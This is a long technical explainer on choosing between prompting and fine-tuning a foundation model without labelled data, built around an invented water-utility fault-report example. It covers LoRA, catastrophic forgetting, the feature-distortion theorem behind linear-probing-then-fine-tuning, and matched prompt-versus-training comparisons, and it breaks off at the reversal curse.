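# Prompting or fine-tuning a foundation model when labelled data are missing: generalisation, catastrophic forgetting and two-stage training

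## The choice between instructing a model and training it further

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), whose examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. Large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are the most familiar kind today. In pretraining, their longest training stage, they learn to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. This stage needs no human annotation. It sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output.

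A team can adapt a foundation model to its own task in two broad ways. Prompting means writing the task into the model's input and leaving the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes the weights. Fine-tuning for a particular task normally requires labels. A label is the correct output for one input, such as "billing" for a customer's complaint about a bill. Labelling usually takes the time of someone who knows the subject, and many teams start without any labels.

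Suppose a water utility wants to use a foundation model to sort 20,000 free-text fault reports into twelve categories, such as burst main, low pressure, discoloured water, faulty meter and "other". Nobody has labelled any of the reports. The utility also uses the model to draft replies to customers and answer engineers' questions about pumps. It can write an instruction for the sorting task, or it can find or make training data and train the model further.

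The water utility is an invented example of a common job. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) describes a language model that labelled 16,316 maintenance records. About 13% of them had too little information to identify the type of maintenance, and 21% had too little to identify what had failed. The utility should expect some reports that no method can sort, because the customer left out the relevant fact.

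### Ways to adapt a model

| Method | Parameters that change | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | A written instruction |
| Few-shot prompting | None | An instruction and a few solved examples |
| Documents in the prompt | None | Reference text, without labels |
| Soft prompt | A short sequence of vectors placed before the input | Labelled examples |
| LoRA | Small matrices added beside the original weights | Labelled examples, or plain text for continued pretraining |
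| Full fine-tuning | All weights | Labelled examples |
| Continued pretraining | Usually all weights | Unlabelled text |

The vocabulary of prompting comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes solved examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, whose input was limited to 2,048 tokens. Some models now accept more than a million tokens (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025, *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*), which leaves room for far more examples.

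Picking up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define it formally. Let $x$ be the new input, $y_1,\dots,y_m$ the candidate answers, and $C$ the context, made up of an optional instruction and $k$ solved examples. The model $\mathcal{M}$ gives each candidate a score $f$, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score:

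$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j} f_{\mathcal{M}}(y_j, C, x)$$

For the utility, $m=12$, and a zero-shot prompt has $k=0$. All of the adaptation is in $C$, so removing $C$ leaves the original model.

The context can also hold documents, such as the utility's own definitions of the twelve categories or a glossary of its pipe network. If there are too many documents to include, a search system can pick the relevant passages for each report, a technique called retrieval. Documents mainly supply facts, and Bohnet and colleagues state that retrieval is known to work better than fine-tuning for that purpose.

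Soft prompts lie between prompting and training. A language model turns every token into a vector before processing it, so an input of $n$ tokens becomes a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a second matrix $P$ with $p$ rows before $X$ and trained only $P$. The rows of $P$ need not match any words, so nobody can write them by hand, and finding good values requires labelled examples. A five-row soft prompt for a model with 11 billion weights had 20,480 trained numbers.

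Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{Z}$ for the set of labelled pairs, and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the correct output. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, token by token. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Brown and colleagues put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The result is a second complete model, as large as the original.

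LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses the same labelled pairs and the same objective but trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, so that a layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $k$ is a matrix dimension, not the number of examples in a prompt. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the utility could add $BA$ to $W_0$ so that the model runs at its old speed, and subtract it again to recover the original.

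Continued pretraining trains a model further on text from one domain or language, using the original pretraining objective, which for most current models is next-token prediction. It usually changes all the weights, although it can also be done with LoRA. The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) reports that as few as 100,000 tokens can help. At 60 words each, the utility's 20,000 reports would come to more than a million tokens. The model would learn how fault reports are written, but nothing in the text connects a report to one of the twelve categories, so the utility would still have to prompt or fine-tune the model afterwards.

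### Four situations that people call "no labelled data"

- No data at all. The utility has not yet opened its reporting line and has only the list of categories. It can write a zero-shot prompt and add its own documents. Any training would have to run on invented reports.
- Unlabelled text only. This is the utility's actual position. Continued pretraining becomes possible, and so do methods in which a model proposes labels for the reports and then trains on them.
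- A handful of labels. An engineer sorts 40 reports in an afternoon. They can go into a few-shot prompt, or into a very small training set.
- Labels from a related task. A neighbouring electricity company has sorted 50,000 of its own fault reports and is willing to share them. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can run, but on inputs and categories that differ from the utility's.

Published results often fail to distinguish these situations. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) noted that many studies of learning from "a few examples" had used large labelled sets to choose the prompt and the training settings. They called this tuned few-shot learning, and reserved the name true few-shot learning for cases where only the few examples are available. They put methods that use data from other tasks in a separate category. A team with 40 labels should therefore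 check how many labels a study used before relying on its accuracy figures.

Labels from a related task can mislead. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that grade the quality of text and found that zero-shot prompting was preferable to fine-tuning when the only available training data came from another domain.

### What the lack of labels rules out

Without labels, the supervised fine-tuning objective cannot be computed, because it compares the model's output with $y$. This matters most where a category rests on convention. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, classified 2,000 descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types. Two small models fine-tuned on about 170,000 labelled attacks reached 76% and 80% accuracy, while three inexpensive commercial models, given one zero-shot prompt, reached 56% to 66%. The best of the three matched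 the trained models on bombings, which the word "bomb" makes easy to identify. On the category "Unknown", all three had F1 scores of 0.03 to 0.09, against 0.61 and 0.65 for the trained models (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms). That category depends on when the database's human coders decided that a description could not be classified. The utility's "other" category is likely to be difficult for the same reason. Meher did not try examples or a more careful prompt, and accepts that these would probably have helped, so the gap is an upper estimate of what labels add.

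Computing costs hardly affect the choice, since the labels are the main expense. At Meher's prices, one pass of a commercial model over 20,000 short reports would cost roughly $2 to $10, and training one of the small models cost $5 to $15.

The utility also lacks a validation set, the labelled examples a team holds back from training to measure error. Without one, it cannot tell whether a system sorts 60% or 90% of reports correctly. If it trains a model on labels from elsewhere, it cannot tell when to stop or which learning rate (the size of each weight update) to use.

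Prompting also suffers from a lack of labelled data, because somebody has to choose the prompt. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, cite earlier work in which formatting alone changed few-shot accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Perez and colleagues used five labelled examples to choose prompts for factual recall tasks, with models up to the size of GPT-3. The chosen prompts scored on average 5 to 7 points below the best available prompt, and often below one picked at random.

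Newer methods use a language model as judge. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) runs two prompts on the same unlabelled input, has the judge pick the better output, and keeps the prompts that win repeatedly. It had the best accuracy among label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. But on a task about geometric shapes, the prompt it chose scored 11.4 points lower than the one labels would have selected, because the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. A stronger judge reduced the problem. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) found that their label-free method came close to its labelled version on 6 of 9 tasks.

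These results are useful, but the researchers could use labels to find where their methods failed. Without labels, the utility would not know whether its reports resemble the easy tasks or the geometric shapes. A small labelled check set would mostly solve this. If an engineer sorts 200 randomly chosen reports and the system's labels match the engineer's on 80% of them, its true accuracy is probably within about 5.5 points of that. Sorting these reports is usually far less work than building a training set, and is worth doing whichever method the utility prefers.

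### Two different harms from training

A model can do well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, state the difference as expected loss under two distributions. Let $f$ be the model, $\ell$ a measure of how wrong an answer is, $P_{\text{id}}$ the distribution that the training examples came from, and $P_{\text{ood}}$ a different one. Then

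$$L_{\text{id}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{id}}}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_{\text{ood}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{ood}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, these are error rates. For example, $P_{\text{id}}$ might be last winter's reports from the city, and $P_{\text{ood}}$ the reports that arrive in a summer drought or from a rural district the utility has just taken over. The twelve categories stay the same, but the inputs change.

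Alderete and colleagues give an example of this out-of-distribution harm. They trained 400-million-parameter models on about 29,000 labelled prompts to classify chatbot requests as safe or unsafe. On new prompts from the same collection, every trained model beat a prompted model of 8 billion parameters. But the trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, while the prompted model wrongly flagged 2% to 3%. A team that compared only in-distribution accuracy would therefore have chosen a model with far more false alarms. The prompted model was also twenty times larger, so training may not be the only cause of the gap.

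Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others. Researchers have known of this since 1989, and call it catastrophic forgetting when the loss is large. Bohnet and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, to tag each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. Full fine-tuning on 64 examples taught it the skill, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell to zero. When given instructions for another task, the model began tagging the words of the instructions. The learning rates were high, from 0.0001 to 0.001, whereas Szep and colleagues give 0.000005 to 0.00005 as typical. The experiment also deliberately left out the usual safeguards, such as stopping early. It therefore shows that forgetting can be total, but gives little indication of how much to expect with typical learning rates and safeguards.

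Out-of-distribution failure and forgetting need different tests and partly different remedies. The utility would detect the first by checking how the model sorted reports from the new district, and the second by checking the model's replies to customers. It could avoid much of the forgetting by keeping the original model for other work and loading the LoRA matrices only to sort reports. This would not help the model sort the drought reports. It also would not help if sorting relied on an ability that training had damaged, such as following a revised instruction when the utility adds a thirteenth category.

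### The question for the evidence

In-distribution accuracy alone cannot show when prompting a model works better than fine-tuning it, and even the accuracy results are mixed. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most zero-shot language models matched or beat a fine-tuned classifier at identifying sentiment, but fine-tuned classifiers beat most of them at identifying genre and topic.

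For the utility, "better" has to cover everything that it uses the model for. One way to write this is as a weighted sum,

$$a\,L_{\text{id}} + b\,L_{\text{ood}} + c\,L_{\text{other}}$$

where $L_{\text{other}}$ is the loss on its other tasks and the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ reflect how much each kind of error costs. Training pays if it lowers the first term by more than it raises the other two. A one-off job on a fixed archive puts nearly all the weight on $a$, and the case for training is then at its strongest, provided that labels can be had. A model that serves the whole company for years, through droughts and mergers, has large $b$ and $c$.

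## Mathematical analysis: why training on a narrow sample can hurt elsewhere

Training can bring $L_{\text{id}}$ down to zero and still leave $L_{\text{ood}}$ high, even with correct labels and an excellent pretrained model. Kumar and colleagues proved this for a model small enough to work through by hand. A feature extractor $B$, which is a $k \times d$ matrix, turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features. A head $v$ then combines the features into one output:

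$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

Pretraining supplies the starting matrix $B_0$, while the head is new and starts at zero or at random values. The correct output has the same form, $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, and $B_0$ is close to $B_\star$, so the pretrained features are good. But the training inputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, span only $m$ of the $d$ dimensions. For example, each number in $x$ might count one word in a fault report. If all the labelled reports date from winter, the word "drought" may never occur, and its count is then zero in every training input.

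A team can keep $B_0$ and train only the head, which researchers call linear probing. Full fine-tuning trains $v$ and $B$ together. If $Y$ holds the correct outputs and the training loss is $\hat L = \|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$, the gradient for $B$ is

$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. The gradient times $u$ is therefore also zero, so no training step changes $Bu$. In the word-count case, the column of $B$ for "drought" keeps its pretrained values while the columns for "frost" and "burst" change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. Training fits the head to the changed features, but the model also uses that head with the unchanged ones.

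### A worked example

Let the true weights be $w=(1,1)$ and the pretrained extractor be $B_0=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which equals $w$ up to scale. There is one training example, $x=(1,0)$ with $y=1$. The model's overall weights are $vB$, where $v$ is now a single number and $B=(b_1,b_2)$.

Training only the head means solving $v/\sqrt2=1$, which gives $v=\sqrt2$ and overall weights $(1,1)$. One example is enough to get both directions right because the pretrained features fix the ratio between their weights.

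Now train everything from $v=0$ in very small steps. The error is $(vb_1-1)^2$, so

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-2(vb_1-1)\,b_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=-2(vb_1-1)\,v,\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=0$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same right-hand side, so $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-\tfrac12$. Training stops when $vb_1=1$, which gives $v^4+\tfrac12v^2-1=0$, so $v\approx0.88$ and $b_1\approx1.13$. Since $b_2$ is still $1/\sqrt2$, the overall weights end near $(1,\,0.62)$. The training error is zero, but for the input $(0,1)$ the model outputs 0.62 instead of 1. If the head starts too large, for example at $v=2$, the weights end near $(1,\,1.37)$ and the output for that input is too high.

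Stopping early would not have helped. The second weight equals $v/\sqrt2$, and $v$ only increases, from 0 to 0.88, so this weight approaches 0.62 from below. At $v=0.5$ the weights are $(0.43,\,0.35)$, which is worse in both directions.

### The theorem

The general result is a floor under the out-of-distribution error of full fine-tuning, at every time $t$ during training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

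- $\Sigma$ is the matrix of second moments of the new inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is its smallest singular value. It is above zero only if the new inputs reach every dimension, including those the training data miss.
- $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)$ measures how far the pretrained features extend into the missed dimensions $S^\perp$. The theorem requires it to be positive.
- $\varphi^2=|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head.
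- $w_\star$ stands for the true overall weights, and $\epsilon$ for the error in the pretrained features.

The theorem also assumes that $m<d-k$ and that training steps are vanishingly small. The worked example meets these conditions if we add a third input whose weight is zero everywhere. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the lower bound is then 0.24, and the actual value at the end of training is 0.38.

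The proof shows that fine-tuning must make at least one of two errors. In the missed dimensions the features never change, so the model can be right there only if the head comes close to $v_\star$. But the head and the features change together, as $v$ and $b_1$ did above, so a large change in the head also changes the features of the training inputs and produces errors on those inputs. The argument applies at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem.

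Kumar and colleagues also showed that as $B_0$ approaches $B_\star$, the out-of-distribution loss of head-only training becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. In-distribution, however, fine-tuning almost surely has the lower loss if the pretrained features are at all imperfect, because it can correct them.

The lower bound subtracts $\epsilon$, so it is negative and therefore uninformative when the pretrained features are poor. It also guarantees errors in some of the missed dimensions, but not necessarily all.

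### Fitting the head first

In the formula, $\varphi$ is the one quantity a team can easily change. If the head starts near the right answer, it needs little adjustment and the features hardly move. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains the head on frozen features and then trains the whole model from that starting point. Others had used this sequence as a rule of thumb, but not to improve accuracy on new kinds of input. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the pretrained features are perfect, LP-FT has zero out-of-distribution error throughout training.

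In the worked example, the first stage already gives $(1,1)$, so the error and gradient are zero and the second stage changes nothing. The second stage is useful in a slightly harder case. Let the truth be $(1,1,1)$, let $B_0$ be proportional to $(1,\,0.8,\,1)$, and let the training data cover the first two inputs separately, each with output 1.

| Method | Weights when the truth is (1, 1) | Weights when the truth is (1, 1, 1) |
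|---|---|---|
| Head only | (1, 1) | (1.10, 0.88, 1.10) |
| Everything, from $v=0$ | (1, 0.62) | (1, 1, 0.66) |
| LP-FT | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1.10) |

With imperfect features, head-only training does not fit the training data. Full fine-tuning and LP-FT both do, but on the third input full fine-tuning is off by 0.34 and LP-FT by 0.10.

### Tests on ten image datasets

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on real image classifiers, with 20,000 to more than a million labelled training images. They used in-distribution validation accuracy to choose each method's settings, such as the learning rate for full fine-tuning, and to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

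| Test images | Head only | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of 6 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, average of 10 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
| Trained on some species (black bears), tested on others (polar bears) | 82.2 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
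| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a near-copy of it, CIFAR-10.1 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |

Moving from head-only training to full fine-tuning gained about 2 points in-distribution but lost an average of 7 across the ten out-of-distribution tests. Most of that loss came from three tests with gaps of 18 to 24 points: the sketches and two sets of images that are unusual for classifiers trained on ImageNet. The average gap over the other seven was little more than 1 point.

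Fine-tuning did better than head-only training when the theorem's conditions did not hold. Its accuracy was 9.6 points higher on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.8 points higher on ImageNetV2, both of which were built to resemble their training sets closely. Fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were weaker. With an older pretrained model, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, it scored 71% on the unfamiliar species, compared with 66% for head-only training.

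Kumar and colleagues tested this explanation in two further ways. They chose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning using the out-of-distribution test labels, which a real team would not have, and head-only training still scored higher, at 67.1% against 61.3%. They also measured how far the features moved on the species data. Fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on familiar species and 0.0167 on unfamiliar ones, while LP-FT moved them about a twentieth as far. The small movement under LP-FT fits the theory well. The movement under fine-tuning fits only loosely, because in the linear model features outside the training directions do not move at all, whereas here the features of unfamiliar species moved almost as much as those of familiar ones.

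### Language models that get a new head

A small language model used as a classifier often has the structure the theorem describes. If the utility adapted RoBERTa, a text encoder from 2019, it would attach and train a new, randomly initialised head with twelve outputs. Tomihari and Sato (2024) studied this case on 13 text-classification datasets in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and changed the features less.

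Their analysis treats training as a small, roughly linear change around the pretrained model. Under this approximation, they again derived the result that features outside the training directions stay fixed, and found a second reason why LP-FT protects features. Training the head alone makes its weights much larger. On one dataset, their overall size grew from about 1 to 25. With a large head, a small change in the features is enough to change the output, so the second stage moves the features less. Training the head first also reduced the change in features under LoRA, from 10.6 units to 4.6 on a dataset of sentence pairs.

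A large head also makes the model overconfident. To correct this, Tomihari and Sato divided the head's outputs by a constant chosen on labelled validation data, which cut the worst gap between stated and actual probability from 64 to 14 percentage points. The utility could use its 200 hand-sorted reports to choose the constant. The analysis covers a single pass over the data, so it may not describe longer training.

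Reward models, which score the quality of replies, usually have a new head too, even when they are built from large language models. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) attributes some of their weakness on unfamiliar inputs to this head, which starts with random weights and distorts the pretrained features during training. The paper's method keeps the original text-generating layer and trains it alongside the new head, so that the shared features must still support text generation.

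### Language models that keep their own output layer

Large language models are normally fine-tuned without a new head. The utility would train the model to write "burst main", using the output layer that pretraining already fitted to the features. The starting error $\varphi$ should then be small, so the theorem gives little reason to expect harm. There is no untrained head for LP-FT to fix, but a similar method trains a soft prompt first.

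Keeping the old output layer does not by itself protect a model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models that have a dedicated head with ones that compute the score from the language model's own probabilities. Even with the same data, loss function and starting model, the models without a new head tended to generalise worse, especially out-of-distribution. A new output layer therefore cannot be the only source of harm, and later theory has identified several others.

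Training on a narrow sample can damage in-context learning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses a simplified version of an attention layer, the part of a language model that compares the current input with the rest of the prompt. A query-key matrix controls the comparison, and a value matrix controls what information the layer passes on. Each task is defined by a vector $\theta$, and the correct output for an input $x$ is $y=\theta^\top x$ plus noise. After pretraining, the layer can infer $\theta$ from solved examples in the prompt, but without examples it always outputs zero.

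Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the layer to solve one task, $\theta_0$, without examples. Substituting their solution for full fine-tuning into the layer gives the prediction

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\theta_0^\top x_i+\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $x_{n+1}$ is the new input and $c$ is any positive constant. With $n=0$ this is $\theta_0^\top x$, the best possible answer. With examples, the new input is only one term among $n+1$, and the prediction drifts towards zero as $n$ grows. The layer has lost the comparison between the new input and the examples, so solved examples now make it worse, even on the task it was trained for.

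Freezing the query-key matrix and training only the value matrix avoids most of this. The next table shows errors calculated with the formulas of Lee and colleagues for five-dimensional inputs, a noise variance of 0.1 and a signal of 1. The lowest possible error is 0.10, and "many examples" means the limit as the number of examples grows.

| Training | No examples, trained task | Many examples, trained task | Many examples, opposite task |
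|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix only, with examples also used in training | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on humanities exam questions. Full fine-tuning raised its zero-shot accuracy but lowered its few-shot accuracy. Training only the value matrices gave a similar zero-shot gain without lowering few-shot accuracy. Adding solved examples to the training improved results on humanities questions but worsened them on science questions. For the utility, a loss of few-shot accuracy would matter when an engineer adds a thirteenth category and tries to explain it with a few examples in the prompt.

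The length of pretraining also matters. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma^{\text{pre}}$ removes $(\sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$ from the pretraining error. If fine-tuning later changes that strength to $\sigma^{\text{ft}}$, the error on this feature becomes $(\sigma^{\text{ft}}-\sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$. When fine-tuning more than doubles the strength, this error is larger than if the model had never learned the feature. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays the damage but also limits how well the model learns the new task.

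Springer and colleagues saw such an effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3% lower on several tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it is unclear how much it matters for larger models.

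Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, traced the effect to the way developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model sensitive to small weight changes. They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and found that, at equal training loss, higher rates led to a greater loss of general ability. Early in training, the features of one of these models shifted in proportion to the step size, but the loss improved less than proportionally. Several small steps therefore reduce the loss as much as one large step while changing the features less. This makes a low learning rate a sensible precaution with a language model, but it would not protect a classifier with a random head, since Kumar and colleagues proved their lower bound on error for infinitely small steps.

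Lowering the LoRA rank $r$ is a less dependable safeguard. According to *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), forgetting depends mainly on the angle between the weight directions that the old and new tasks use. When that angle is large, the rank makes little difference. Forgetting varied across ranks by about 1% in synthetic tests and by 10 to 19% on real benchmarks.

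### When examples in the context beat training

Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, but it can still fail on unfamiliar inputs because in-context learning also depends on what earlier training covered. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single attention layer that answers by finding the examples in its prompt that match the new input. If the new inputs lie at right angles to everything in its training data, the layer spreads its attention evenly and does no better than guessing. Fine-tuning on the new inputs fixes this, but may harm or improve performance on the old ones, depending on how the two sets are related. Prompting has a practical advantage because pretraining has covered far more than one team's labelled sample.

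For inputs from the same source as the examples, Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give an exact rule for comparing context with weights. They measure the value of data by the number of bits it saves in predicting new answers. On average, for either method,

$$\text{gain}=\text{information stored}+\text{prior repair}-\text{decoding loss}$$

Information stored is what the context or the new weights retain about the answer. Prior repair is the benefit of learning what answers look like in general, such as the names of the twelve categories. Decoding loss is information that the model holds but does not use. A language model's context keeps everything that fits into it, so as long as all the examples fit, fine-tuning can outperform prompting by at most the decoding loss. Once there are too many examples to fit, the context loses information that training could still store.

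Chlon and Huang checked this on a small transformer trained to solve regression tasks. When all the examples fitted into the context, learning in context did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query. When the context had room for only 8 examples, fine-tuning did better once 128 were available. With room for 16, it did better once 256 were available. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fine-tuning did better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token even though the text fitted into the context, so GPT-2 was using its prompt poorly.

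Several thousand labelled fault reports would fit into a million-token context. If the utility had that many and a fine-tuned model still beat the same model with all of them in its prompt, the gap would be due to decoding loss. A model that used long prompts better could then narrow the gap without any training.

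## Matched comparisons: the same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Suppose the utility's engineer has sorted 64 reports. The utility can put all 64 into a language model's prompt or fine-tune the same model on them. Comparing the two options isolates the effect of the method, and four studies from 2023 to 2026 come close to doing this. Fine-tuning did clearly better than prompting in some of their tests and clearly worse in others. Most of the variation comes from what the model had to learn and how the researchers trained it.

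### What a fair comparison requires

- **The same model.** If a large prompted model beats a small trained one, the cause may be size.
- **The same examples.** Fine-tuning can use thousands of examples that would not fit into a prompt, so a study has to give both methods the same set.
- **Good settings for both methods.** Fine-tuning needs enough epochs, which are passes over the training data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point to earlier studies that favoured prompting after training for one epoch, or for two to five. In their own experiments the best epoch was typically 7.5 for Llama-2 models, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3. Prompts need the same care. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With a standard few-shot prompt it answered "yes" almost every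 time and got 53.9% right. With the rule and no examples, it got 92.9% right.
- **A score that means the same for both.** Accuracy usually qualifies. The probability that a model assigns to a correct text does not, for reasons that Ghosh and colleagues explain.

Fine-tuning and prompting with the same examples can require different amounts of compute. Fine-tuning requires more at the start, while a long prompt increases the compute needed for every query.

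### Models of equal size

By 2022 several researchers had concluded that fine-tuned models do worse on unfamiliar inputs than prompted ones. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), noticed that most of the comparisons behind this conclusion used models of very different sizes. One compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with 350 million parameters to a prompted GPT-3 with 175 billion.

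Mosbach and colleagues used seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave both methods 16 labelled examples. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from the RTE and MNLI datasets. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a dataset designed to detect when models rely on shared words. For instance, "The driver thanked the nurse" does not follow from "The nurse thanked the driver", although the words are the same. Fine-tuning kept the pretrained output layer and ran for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. The researchers repeated everything with ten different sets of examples.

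The next table gives the accuracy of fine-tuning on HANS minus that of prompting, in percentage points, for models of equal size.

| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | +1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored 11 and 7 points higher than the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model, so the older conclusion could be due to the difference in size alone. With Pythia, another family of open models, fine-tuning scored 0 to 8 points higher than prompting at equal size.

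Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also outperformed prompting at 30 billion parameters, but the figures above show roughly a tie. For these figures, they stopped each training run according to its in-distribution accuracy. Their main plots instead use the stopping point with the best accuracy on HANS, which favours fine-tuning because a prompt has no stopping point to choose. A team could choose a stopping point in a similar way with few labels. For a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 50 HANS examples during training had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full test. If the utility fine-tunes a model, 50 sorted reports from the new district could help it decide when to stop.

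The prompted models were weak by current standards. The largest averaged only 61.7% on RTE itself, which has two possible answers, and 32 RTE examples did not fit within the models' input limit. On a third task, recognising paraphrases, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer. The study shows that fine-tuning does not have to generalise worse, but it does not show how well a current model would use the same examples.

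### Facts needed in a different form

The utility also wants its model to answer questions about the pipe network. Suppose a document states that valve 212 supplies Mill Lane, and an engineer asks which valve supplies Mill Lane. The model can answer easily if the document is in the prompt. If it was instead trained on the sentence, it learns to continue "Valve 212 supplies" with "Mill Lane", but often can't name the valve when given the street. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

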